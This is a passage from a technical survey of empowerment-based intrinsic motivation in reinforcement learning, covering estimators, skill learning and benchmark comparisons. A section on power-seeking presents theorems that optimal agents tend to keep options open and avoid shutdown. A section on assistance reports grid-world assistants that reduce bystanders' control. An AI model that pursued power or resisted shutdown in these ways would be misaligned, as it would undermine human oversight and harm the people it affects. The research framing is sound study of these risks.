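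Belikov points out that guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the outcome, because a given change of state has few possible causes, while an agent in the middle of a grid has many possible next states. With continuous actions, empowerment can be infinite. A robot that can set and sense its position exactly can encode a message of any length in the decimal places of that position. Larger movements also raise the estimate, so an agent without a limit on its actions would learn to make bigger ones.

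### A Gaussian channel in latent space

For continuous actions, a common approach is to assume that the latent state responds roughly linearly to small changes in them:

$$s' = G a + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and the matrix $G$ depends on the current state. A limit on the average squared size of the actions, called the power, keeps the capacity finite. LatentGCE, which Zhao, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns latent spaces in which this approximation holds. The capacity then has an almost closed form, so the estimator needs neither a guesser nor a search over action sequences.

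$G$ splits into independent directions, each with a gain $g_i$ that says how far the latent moves per unit of action. If direction $i$ gets power $P_i$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the capacity is

$$\max_{\sum_i P_i = P}\; \sum_i \frac12 \log_2\!\Big(1 + \frac{g_i^2 P_i}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Take two directions with gains of 2 and 1, a noise variance of 1 and a total power of 1. The best split gives 0.875 of the power to the stronger direction and 0.125 to the weaker one. The capacity is

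$$\tfrac12 \log_2 4.5 + \tfrac12 \log_2 1.125 = 1.17 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose the encoder multiplies every latent value by ten. The gains become 20 and 10. If the estimator still assumes a noise variance of 1, the best split is almost even and the estimate rises to 6.66 bits, although nothing in the environment has changed. An agent's empowerment reward could therefore grow or shrink as the encoder trained, even if its control over the environment stayed the same. If the reward's gradients reached the encoder, training could increase the reward without limit by stretching the latent space.

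Measuring the noise in the same latent space solves this problem. A tenfold stretch multiplies the noise variance by 100 as well, so the ratio in the formula stays the same and the answer is 1.17 bits again.

Another limitation, according to *Scaling Empowered Agents*, is that LatentGCE needs experience of enough different action sequences in the places where empowerment is high, which is harder to get as the number of dimensions grows.

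### Potential and effective empowerment

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the channel capacity, which measures how much control a state offers. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular set of behaviours transmits from that state. The two can differ because an agent may have many options and use few of them.

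These behaviours are usually skills. A skill is a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ with an extra input $z$, which the agent picks at the start and then keeps while it reacts to what it sees. (This $z$ is a label for a behaviour, unrelated to the latent sample in a Dreamer model.) With $s_+$ for a later state, chosen at random with nearer ones more likely, the two quantities are

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^\pi(z; s_+ \mid s_0), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_\pi \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

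At door P, four equally likely skills that press four different buttons have an effective empowerment of 2 bits, the same as the door's potential. If two of the skills press the same button, only three pictures can appear and the effective empowerment is 1.5 bits, though the potential is still 2 bits.

Skill-learning methods maximise the effective quantity. They train a classifier to recognise the skill from the states it leads to, then reward each skill for being recognisable:

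$$r = \log q(z \mid s_0, s_+) - \log p(z)$$

This is the guess-the-action bound with a skill in place of the action sequence. Training pushes the skills apart until their outcomes are easy to distinguish. Because the starting state is fixed, the objective does not reward the agent for moving to a state with more options. Ji, Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. Skills that maximise effective empowerment take the hiker down the mountain by different trails, while a policy for increasing potential empowerment takes the hiker to the top, where all the trails are available.

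Skills can still help to estimate potential empowerment, because the control that any set of skills achieves is a lower bound on the maximum possible. *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses this bound in a method called SEE. One policy learns skills, and their average expected reward from a state serves as the estimate of that state's potential empowerment. A second policy uses the estimate as its reward. In each episode, the second policy first moves the agent to a state, and a randomly chosen skill starts from there, so the estimate improves in the states the second policy reaches. If the skills are poor at a state, the estimate there is too low.

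To evaluate a skill in imagination, an agent needs a model of where the skill leads. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, a 2024 paper by Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, replaces the mutual information between skills and states with an objective that needs only predictions of a latent code, so the model doesn't have to simulate full observations. This matters most when observations are large and noisy, because a simulator has to reproduce the noise. In their experiments, the method learned roughly as many distinct skills as a leading algorithm that had access to the environment's true dynamics.

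### Estimating empowerment from logged data

All of these methods let the agent interact with its environment. A log of someone else's behaviour is harder to use because it doesn't record what the behaviour was meant to achieve, and the policy that produced it may have used only some of the available options. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates potential empowerment from such a log without further interaction.

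Their method learns 50 skills that nobody ever carries out. For each skill, networks predict how likely the agent is to be found in any given later state, with nearer times counting for more. Write $M_z(s, a, s_+)$ for the chance that the agent is later in state $s_+$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows skill $z$. The networks can learn this from single logged transitions, because it obeys a recursion:

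$$M_z(s, a, s_+) = (1-\gamma)\,[s = s_+] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[M_z(s', a', s_+)\big]$$

The first term covers the present, and its bracket is 1 if the agent is already in $s_+$ and 0 otherwise. The second covers everything from the next state $s'$ on, where the skill picks the action $a'$. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a transition from the log, an unrelated state from the log as $s_+$, and a random skill.
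2. Move the predictions towards the right-hand side of the recursion.
3. Sample latent futures for all the skills from the current predictions and measure how easy the skills are to tell apart.
4. Change the skills' actions to make them easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the logged actions.

After a million steps, the empowerment estimate for a state measures how distinguishable the 50 skills are when started from that state. It can't exceed $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits.

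Garg and colleagues represent each skill's future as a Gaussian in latent space with a fixed variance, to make sampling easy. A similar assumption failed when the latent space stretched. Here the training loss keeps the scale fixed, because the same distances also determine the predicted probabilities, and stretching would make those predictions worse. The method is still weak in one respect, because it samples points from the Gaussians without checking that they correspond to real states.

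In a deterministic world with continuous states, any two skills whose paths never meet would count as completely distinct, even if the paths were only a millimetre apart. Nearly every state would then have close to the maximum empowerment. Garg and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the skills' actions so that nearby paths overlap. On the one task where they tested different amounts of noise, a thousandfold change made little difference to the average estimate.

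These estimates can't be checked against true values, so the evidence consists of maps that look sensible. In a maze, the estimate was highest at corridor junctions and low in dead ends. It collapsed at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent to a random exit, as it should when the agent can't choose the outcome. With a four-legged robot and a ball, the estimate peaked when the robot stood at the ball and dropped sharply after the robot kicked the ball away.

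Four existing estimators, adapted to logged data, did worse. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another was noisy but captured the rough pattern, and a third produced almost unbounded values. The fourth compares each real action with seven alternatives, which limits its estimates to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and it also produced no useful map.

The new method can still underestimate empowerment when the logged actions lack variety. In one dataset, the robot did little except dribble whenever it was near the ball. When the penalty for straying from the logged actions was too strong, all the skills consisted of dribbling too, and the map showed low empowerment near the ball, where the robot had the most options. The estimate reflected what the robot did in the log rather than what it could do. Garg and colleagues found that the penalty has to stay within a range of about a factor of ten.

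### How much control a planner needs

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, use latent empowerment to judge world models instead of rewarding agents. They wanted to know what makes a planner succeed when it searches for actions inside a learned latent model. Their estimate is a version of the Gaussian channel:

$$m = \frac12 \log \det\big(I + E^{-1} S\big)$$

To find $S$, they take an expert's action sequence, perturb it randomly 64 times and measure how much the predicted latent spreads out. They repeat this at 32 points in the data. $E$ is the covariance of the predictor's measured errors, scaled up to match its error over the whole prediction. Any invertible linear change of the latent space transforms both matrices in the same way, so stretching the space tenfold leaves $m$ unchanged.

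The perturbations follow the spread of actions in the data, with no search for the best distribution, so $m$ can fall short of the channel's capacity. In the example with gains of 2 and 1, splitting the power evenly gives 1.08 bits instead of 1.17. The noise also includes errors from what the predictor has not learned, as well as any randomness in the world, so more training can raise $m$ without giving the agent new options. This is suitable for testing the model, but a reward based on $m$ would favour places the model already predicts well.

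Wu and colleagues computed $m$ for 137 saved copies of world models from different stages of training, on three tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, reaching with a two-jointed arm and moving between two rooms. They then compared $m$ with how often a planner using each copy reached its goal. Success rose with empowerment up to a point, beyond which it mostly did not depend on empowerment.

| Task | Turning point (nats) | Rank correlation below | Rank correlation above |
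|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 129 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Reaching | 65 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Two rooms | 59 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

A planner evidently needs enough distinguishable futures to include the desired one, and having more than that helps little. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the turning points come from the same data and copies from one training run aren't independent. Still, a fourth environment, an unfamiliar maze, fits the pattern. The models' median there was only 20 nats, well below all three turning points, and the correlation was 0.87.

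Empowerment values also weren't comparable across tasks. When Wu and colleagues pooled the three tasks, the correlation was 0.40, and for models trained by four other methods it was 0.12. Their full score caps empowerment at 82 nats and multiplies it by measures of the predictor's accuracy and of how rarely the planner exploits the predictor's errors. With this score, the two pooled correlations rose to 0.88 and 0.75. On a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, median empowerment was 236 nats, but empowerment didn't predict success at all. Success depended on whether the gripper closed on the cube, and a model can have a huge number of distinguishable futures without representing that event correctly.

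## What empowerment-seeking agents do, and where the measure misleads

Researchers had long predicted that an agent seeking empowerment would gather resources, change its surroundings and stay alive, but had shown this only in small, simple worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues tested the prediction in larger worlds with their two-policy method, SEE.

### Gathering options, then using them

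For the first 100 steps of each episode, one policy moves the agent towards states where many skills are available. The other policy then carries out a randomly chosen skill for up to 300 steps, or 900 in the game environment.

| Environment | What counts as the outcome | First phase | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot and ball) | All 42 measurements | Walks to the centre of the arena | Walk off in different directions |
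| AntSoccer (same robot and ball) | The ball's position | Walks up to the ball | Kick or dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench (gripper and three cubes) | The cubes' positions | Moves in behind the cubes and stays | Knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic (game) | The inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and craft more tools |

The first two rows differ mainly in which measurements count as the outcome. When all of them count, the agent can be highly empowered without touching the ball, but when only the ball's position counts, it has to go to the ball.

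The two policies depend on each other. When the researchers trained both from the same starting states, without switching from one to the other within an episode, the skills still worked at the start, but the first policy no longer reliably reached the cubes or the centre of the arena.

Two older methods did much worse on the robot tasks. Mohamed and Rezende's method, which predicts the action sequence from its outcome, was unstable and hardly moved the four-legged robot. With LatentGCE, the agent sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where the agent has less control over it. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, which makes the comparison less certain.

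In Craftax-Classic, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, without any reward from the game. The best earlier result from exploration without a task was about 5.5 after the same number of steps. However, SEE's step count excludes about 0.9 extra steps for every counted one. In these extra steps, the researchers ran new skills from copies of the game's state at the switch, to teach a classifier to recognise skills. SEE has no world model, so it needs a simulator that can copy an exact state. A world model could generate these branches in imagination, but the researchers did not try this.

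The agents collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training, they built shelters out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. They also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons, which makes sense because an agent can't influence its environment after it dies. An agent rewarded only for each step it survived learned to stay alive but not to do the more complex crafting. The pictures of shelters come from selected episodes in all five training runs, so they don't show how often the agents built shelters.

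### Control over things that do not matter

In Craftax-Classic, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over only the 12 inventory entries, although the policies saw all 1,345 numbers in the observation. If health, hunger and thirst had counted too, the agent could have gained empowerment by controlling their exact levels. Suppose health has eight levels and the agent has a skill for ending up at each one. These skills transmit 3 bits, even though most of them consist of getting hurt. Avoiding death does not rule this out, because an injured agent can still choose among the remaining health levels.

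Empowerment has a counterpart to the noisy-TV problem, in which a television attracts a curious agent because its pictures are unpredictable. Suppose the hall with four doors also contains a dial with 1,024 positions, connected to nothing. Once the agent knows how the dial works, turning it brings no surprise and no information gain. But the dial still offers 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as the four buttons behind door P, so it attracts an empowerment-seeking agent simply because the agent can control its position perfectly.

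Excluding the dial from the outcome solves the problem, but the designer has to know that the dial is useless. In Craftax-Classic, counting only the inventory also steers the agent towards the game's score, since several achievements are for collecting or crafting an item, so the result is weaker evidence that empowerment alone leads to useful behaviour.

Some pointless forms of control remain whichever variables are chosen. A classifier can learn to recognise skills from tiny movements, so the skills earn a high reward while doing little. To prevent this in the robot tasks, Ji and colleagues added random noise to the classifier's input, so that skills had to differ by more than the noise. They also made the classifier recognise each skill only by the direction in which the skill moves the agent through a learned feature space.

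Both measures helped, but the estimates could still mislead. A more flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates in Ant even though the agent explored less. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 cells with the flexible classifier and 539 with the restricted one. Another version trained the classifier only on skills that started from the state being scored, which is closer to the definition of empowerment. It worked best in Craftax-Classic, but in Ant it fitted small perturbations and the first policy hardly moved.

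The game's achievements did not always track empowerment either. SEE's reward includes a normalising term that makes its estimates a lower bound on empowerment but discourages exploration, so the researchers phase it in during training. Training without the term at all raised the number of achievements above nine, but the resulting values no longer estimated empowerment. Some of the progress in the game may therefore come from exploration early in training, before the term is fully phased in.

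### Letting a causal model choose what counts

Learning a causal model could replace part of the designer's work. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL). ECL first trains an ordinary model in which every variable can influence every other, then learns a causal mask, a table of 0s and 1s that records which variables each variable or action influences. An exploration policy steers the agent toward situations where empowerment is higher under the masked model than under the ordinary one, and the resulting data improve the mask.

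In practice, Cao and colleagues simplify this objective to the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$D_{KL}\big(p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M) \,\|\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big)$$

where $M$ is the mask. This term can be large even if every action leads to the same result, because it measures how much the mask changes the prediction. It is closer to a disagreement reward than to empowerment, so ECL's results say little about empowerment itself.

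The clearest test used a simulated environment where the agent had to work out how objects influence one another. The researchers compared the recovered links with the true ones using the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every link and reports no false ones. When the causal structure was densest, ECL scored 0.97, compared with 0.94 for an existing method that used the same kind of causal discovery. With a second kind, the scores were 0.93 and 0.85. On simpler structures, both methods in the first comparison were almost perfect, leaving little room for improvement. Even a perfect mask would not exclude the dial, because the agent's actions cause its position.

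A related method, from *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025), can exclude it by using the task reward. The method estimates how strongly each part of the action affects the reward and weights an empowerment bonus accordingly. Removing the bonus lowered the average return from 12,594 to 10,986 in simulated running, and from 936 to 785 in a task where a one-legged robot has to stand. Differences on several other movement tasks were small, and each result averages only four runs. An agent without a task could not use this method, because the method needs a reward to determine which kinds of control matter.

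*CAIMAN* (2025), which teaches a legged robot to move objects, uses a simpler reward called causal action influence. This reward measures how much the robot's action can affect its surroundings, and the paper describes it as a conceptual lower bound on empowerment.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study of how children and adults learn about causes, argues that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. Examples from the hall suggest that both claims are too strong. Discovering that door T shows random pictures improves an agent's model but gives it no more control. The agent can also gain control without learning anything, by walking from a familiar dead end to a familiar junction. The connection between learning and empowerment is more plausible when an agent is discovering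 how to use something, such as the buttons behind door P.

### Why empowered states tend to be central

The agents in the arena walked to its centre, and Ji and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, give a mathematical reason. Let $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ be the set of all distributions over future states that the agent can produce from $s_0$ by following different policies. In a finite world, potential empowerment is

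$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The formula finds the distribution $q$ whose greatest divergence from any achievable future is as small as possible. Empowerment is that greatest divergence, like the radius of the smallest circle that encloses a set of points. At door P, the best $q$ gives each of the four pictures a probability of 1/4. A policy that always presses the same button produces one picture with certainty, so its divergence from $q$ is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The best skills always have this greatest divergence from $q$, as the four single-button policies do here.

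The centre in this theorem is a distribution over futures, not a place, so calling high-empowerment states central is an interpretation. Small grid worlds support it. In an open 5-by-5 grid, the middle square had the highest empowerment. In another grid, a key at the top of a hallway gave access to extra squares. The agent fetched the key first and then went to the middle, so the most central state included having the key.

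Doorways can be central too. Ji and colleagues show that empowerment also measures how much faster the agent reaches future states by committing to a skill instead of choosing one at random for each attempt. At door P, random presses take four attempts on average to bring up a particular picture, while pressing the right button takes one. This fourfold speedup corresponds to $\log_2(4/1) = 2$ bits.

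Where empowerment is highest also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In a grid divided by a wall with an opening near the corner, empowerment over a short horizon was highest in the middle of each side. Over a longer horizon, it was highest at the opening, where choosing a direction has the greatest effect on where the agent ends up.

### When empowerment helps with later tasks

If high-empowerment states give access to many futures, they might be good places to wait for an unknown task. Salge, Glackin and Polani similarly proposed, in their AI Empowerment Hypothesis, that empowerment motivates behaviour useful for a range of goals. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for finite worlds in which the possible tasks are evenly spread over the states.

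Their theorem draws a separate reward for each state from a bell curve with a mean of zero. If all states have equal weight, the variance equals the number of states. The agent then sees the rewards and picks the best skill it has already learned. Let $J$ be the average return it gets this way. The theorem states that

$$J(s_0) \geq \frac{I(z; s_+ \mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c \approx 0.80$$

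where $I(z; s_+ \mid s_0)$ is the effective empowerment of the skills in nats. The guaranteed return is thus about half the effective empowerment.

Suppose the four pictures behind door P are the only possible outcomes. Each picture's reward has a variance of 4, and the agent has one skill per button. Always pressing the same button gives an average return of zero, while picking the best button for each task gives 2.06. The skills transmit 1.39 nats, so the theorem guarantees a return of at least 0.69, a loose bound that gets looser as the number of separate outcomes grows.

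Because this is only a lower bound, a state with more empowerment isn't necessarily better. Suppose one room has two buttons, each of which always shows its own picture. Another has three buttons, each of which shows its own picture 80% of the time and each of the other two pictures 10% of the time. If each picture's reward has a standard deviation of 1, the two rooms compare as follows.

| Room | Empowerment | Average return from the best button |
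|---|---|---|
| Two reliable buttons | 1 bit | 0.56 |
| Three unreliable buttons | 0.66 bits | 0.59 |

The second room has less empowerment but gives a higher return, because a third choice makes up for the lower reliability. Ji and colleagues give a similar example with buttons that are 77% reliable, but in theirs the order reverses only because they give the three-outcome world more variable rewards.

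In a continuous world, an agent can have high empowerment and still have almost no effect on its reward. Suppose a robot can stop its hand at any of 1,024 points within a millimetre and can tell these points apart perfectly, so it has 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best and worst points differ in reward by at most 0.001. Adding more points in the same space increases empowerment without limit, but this difference still can't exceed 0.001.

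Uneven tasks cause the same problem in finite worlds. If every task concerns the pictures behind the doors, all 1,024 positions of the useless dial give the same return, so its 10 bits do not help the agent adapt. Ji and colleagues prove that this can happen at any level of empowerment. For uneven tasks, the guarantee must be multiplied by the square root of the variance in the direction where rewards vary least, so it is zero if rewards never vary in some direction.

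The AI Empowerment Hypothesis therefore holds only in a limited form. Empowerment is useful when the outcomes it counts are roughly those that matter for later tasks. This is also why the choice of inventory was so important in Craftax-Classic.

### The link to power-seeking

Ji and colleagues compare their results with the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). These theorems apply to agents that already have a reward function and act optimally for it, and show that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. Many worlds in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have these symmetries, because shutdown removes options.

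*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the main result in terms of sets of possible futures. If the futures available from state $s$ include a copy of those available from $s'$, then $s$ gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions. Power here is roughly the agent's average optimal return across reward functions. To define "most", the theorem considers every way of reassigning rewards to different states, for any finite collection of reward functions. Suppose the single picture behind door K and the four behind door P are all different, and each has an independent random value. The most valuable picture is then behind door P in four cases out of five.

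The dial example shows that this result also depends on tasks being evenly spread. If the dial's 1,024 positions and the four pictures behind door P all have independent random values, the best outcome is a dial position in 99.6% of cases. If only the pictures ever have value, the agent has no reason to use the dial. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out a related ambiguity in the word "power", which can mean the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants. Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, including those the agent doesn't want.

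An empowerment-seeking agent has control as its goal, whereas Turner's agents seek power as a means to some other goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) draws this distinction for a variant of AIXI, the theoretical model of an ideal agent. It argues that the drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open can itself produce power-seeking, which may conflict with human interests if nothing restrains it. The SEE agents' tools and shelters are a small-scale example of this behaviour, although nobody in the game was trying to stop them.

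### Empowering someone else

An assistant can also maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own, which lets it help without guessing what the person wants. But increasing one person's control can reduce another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in 5-by-5 grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. Yang and colleagues tested four versions of the assistant with different abilities, in 100 random layouts each, and measured empowerment three steps ahead. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities, maximising the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment more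 often, in 49% to 96% of layouts. The highest figure came from a version that could freeze the bystander for three steps. With the same ability, the empowerment-maximising assistant had its lowest rate, 27%, possibly because its calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random. Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the layouts where maximising only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected less reward.

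## Experiments that compare the objectives

Most experiments so far come from researchers testing their own reward on tasks they chose. A fairer comparison gives every reward the same agent, tasks and amount of experience. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) compared eight rewards this way, in agents without a world model. The agents explored for up to 2 million steps and then had 100,000 steps to learn a task with a simulated walker, four-legged robot or arm. The agents didn't solve the benchmark with any of the rewards.

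*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) tested seven rewards in DreamerV2 on the same tasks, with images as input. With a world model, exploring first helped for every type of reward. Plan2Explore reached 77% of the reference score, compared with 39% for a disagreement reward without a world model. But the best type of reward depended on the body. With the arm, random actions and skill learning did better than curiosity.

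### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues compared 24 rewards in DreamerV3. Nine are curiosity rewards, such as prediction error, disagreement and learning progress. Four are entropy rewards, which send the agent to states it has rarely visited. The other eleven are competency rewards, such as empowerment and skill learning, which encourage the agent to gain control over outcomes. Because gradients from these rewards do not reach the world model, a reward can improve the model only by leading the agent to better data.

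The researchers combined the rewards with three ways of training the latent state. DreamerV3 reconstructs the image with a decoder. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's features of the next image from past latent states and actions. R2-Dreamer matches a projection of the current latent state to the features of the current image. To keep the encoder from collapsing without a decoder, both alternatives compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between predicted feature $i$ and actual feature $j$ across a batch, and minimise

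$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + 0.0005 \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

A constant feature correlates with nothing, so the first sum penalizes the encoder by one point. The second sum penalizes features that duplicate each other.

The agents explored for 1 million steps in the control tasks and 5 million in Craftax. The main tests were:

- 25 control tasks, with joint positions and similar body measurements as input and only the decoder version of the world model
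- Craftax, with images as input
- transfer between standing, walking and running with a two-legged walker, with either kind of input

In a zero-shot test, the agent attempts a task that it has never pursued in the environment. A separate network learns to predict the task's rewards from those the agent happens to receive while exploring. A task policy then trains on these predictions inside the world model.

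The few-shot tests measure how well the agent learns with practice. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones. They first trained these new networks inside the frozen world model. The agent then practised the task for 200,000 steps with the walker or 500,000 in Craftax, while the world model continued to learn. Starting with a new policy matters because a policy left over from exploration could itself help or hinder the agent, which would obscure the value of the world model.

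### Which rewards built the most useful models

On the 25 control tasks, many rewards led to zero-shot policies as good as those of an agent trained on the task, so these tasks do little to distinguish the better rewards from one another. Craftax was harder, and the best zero-shot policy reached only 51% of the trained agent's score. Plain prediction error on the latent state did very well there. Many entropy and competency rewards beat random actions on the control tasks but not in Craftax.

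Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and averaged the top four in each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53, each with the latent training that suited it best, which was the decoder for curiosity and entropy and NE-Dreamer for competency. Curiosity's lead over entropy is partly due to the method, which left out curiosity's five weakest rewards but counted all four of entropy's. Competency came last even though its seven weakest rewards were left out.

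The next table gives average few-shot gains for ten of the rewards. A gain of 20 means that the difference in final score between an agent that explored first and one that learned from scratch was 20% of a fully trained agent's score, in favor of exploring first.

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL (distance from stored states, in learned features) | Entropy | 25.8 |
| Never Give Up (episodic times lifelong novelty) | Curiosity | 23.8 |
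| Random network distillation (RND) | Curiosity | 20.1 |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8 |
| MAX (disagreement between predicted distributions) | Curiosity | 18.0 |
| Vanilla Curiosity (plain latent prediction error) | Curiosity | 17.7 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) | Curiosity | 12.8 |
| Conditional information gain | Curiosity | 10.7 |
| C-TeC (distance to a sampled future state) | Curiosity | 0.8 |
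| APT, modified | Entropy | −1.7 |

An entropy reward has the highest of these averages, so the family ranking does not mean that curiosity always scores highest. Keller and colleagues trained APT's features with a different loss from the original, which may explain APT's low score.

Elaborate versions of a reward often did no better than simple ones. Plain prediction error beat ICM, and plain disagreement beat both MAX and conditional information gain. A good world model may already provide good enough features for curiosity. However, the averages cover nine settings from only two tasks, walker running and Craftax, so differences as small as the one between RND and disagreement are not meaningful.

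In their driving experiments, Khanzada and Kwon also computed every curiosity reward in the same Dreamer latent space. Their results partly agree with the earlier ones, because ICM again did worse than both RND and disagreement before any practice. Their few-shot test differed because they kept the world model frozen during practice.

None of the 24 rewards led to skills for all six tasks in a simulated kitchen. After exploring with RND, a robot arm opened the microwave every time. Proto-RL was the only reward that led to any success at turning on a burner, at 20%, and no reward led to a policy that could open the hinged cabinet. Some of these runs used different versions of the code, so the results don't support a precise ranking.

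### Why control did badly from images

Empowerment and skill learning did much worse with images than with body measurements. Keller and colleagues suspect that estimates of mutual information become unreliable when observations are large, but the particular versions of the rewards they used could also explain the difference.

All four empowerment rewards measure control over only one step, so they leave out any control that takes several actions. They also measure control over the model's memory, which can record even actions that have no effect on the world. The reward may therefore be high almost everywhere and give the agent little guidance.

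The skill methods had a different disadvantage, because neither the world model nor the task policies received the skill as an input. An agent could therefore learn a useful skill during exploration and have no way to use it later. The comparison shows how well these rewards collect data, but not how useful the skills are. Ji and colleagues obtained much better results from empowerment in Craftax-Classic, but they used a billion steps and exact game data, and counted only the inventory as the outcome.

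### Never Give Up

The largest gain in Craftax came from Never Give Up with the decoder. After 500,000 steps of practice, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. The 500,000 steps don't include the 5 million steps of exploration, so exploring first saves experience overall only if several tasks share the same world model.

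Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed the reward to solve a problem with RND and similar bonuses. Once a place is familiar, the agent has no reason to return, even if the way to somewhere new leads through it. They therefore multiply novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t}} \times \min\big(\max(\alpha_t, 1),\, 5\big)$$

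Here $n_t$ estimates how often the agent has already seen something similar in this episode. The agent stores inverse-dynamics features of every observation in a memory, compares the current features with the nearest stored ones, and empties the memory when the episode ends. The lifelong factor $\alpha_t$ is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which RND's error exceeds its running average.

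Suppose the agent has seen a place four times in the current episode. The first factor is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. If RND's error is two standard deviations above average, the second factor, $\alpha_t$, is 3 and the reward is 1.5. If the error is below average, $\alpha_t$ is 1 and the reward is 0.5. The agent therefore still gets a reward for visiting a familiar place in each new episode, but the reward shrinks as it stays there.

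Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the inverse-dynamics features in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Their agent explored each branch of the maze before turning back. With random features, it moved back and forth between two positions, because the changing colours made every view look new. An agent rewarded by RND alone also failed to explore. A television with a remote control would be a harder test of the inverse-dynamics features, because the agent's actions did not cause the noise in the maze.

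On Atari, the full agent averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, where RND had found no positive reward, and 100,000 in *Private Eye*. It needed 35 billion frames of experience to reach these scores. The lifelong factor did not always help. A simpler version of the agent averaged 15,200 points in *Pitfall!* without it and 9,400 with it, although scores varied widely between runs.

Keller and colleagues think the Never Give Up reward suits Craftax because its memory complements that of the world model. But in their version, the memory contains only earlier states from the trajectory that the agent is scoring, which is at most 15 steps long in an imagined rollout. This memory can discourage the agent from planning to walk in a small circle, but not from returning to a place it left a hundred steps ago. The average gains also suggest that the episodic factor plays a modest role, since RND without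 it gained 20.1, only 3.7 points less than Never Give Up.

### Why conditional information gain changed places

Conditional information gain reduces the reward for steps that would provide the same information as earlier steps in a rollout. It did better than ordinary disagreement in *CIG*, the paper that introduced it. With all twelve tests pooled, it had a more than 79% chance of outscoring any given competitor on a randomly chosen test. Keller and colleagues found the reverse in a comparison that differed in almost every respect, with a gain of 10.7 for conditional information gain and 19.8 for disagreement.

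| | *CIG* | Keller and colleagues (few-shot gains) |
|---|---|---|
| World model | DreamerV2, with a decoder | DreamerV3, with three ways of training the latent |
| Tasks | Three grid worlds and four robot tasks, plus noisy versions of five of these | Running with a walker; Craftax |
| Measure | Coverage, or tasks completed by chance, during exploration | Score after practising a task |
| Predictors | Same ensemble for both rewards | A different ensemble for each reward |
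| Added noise | In five of twelve tests | None |

The difference in measures may matter most. Coverage counts a place once, but a policy needs accurate predictions, which can take many visits to learn. Two agents with equal coverage can also collect very different data. *CIG* reports that, in a puzzle with nine buttons, APT reached about as many arrangements as conditional information gain but pressed the buttons about ten times as often. Nobody measured which agent's data made the better world model for later tasks.

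Which reward works best also depends on the task. Subtracting repeated information helps most when many steps of a rollout give information about the same gap in the model, as when a four-legged robot is still learning to walk through a maze. It helps little where exploring is easy. Exploring may be fairly easy with the walker, but it isn't in Craftax, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

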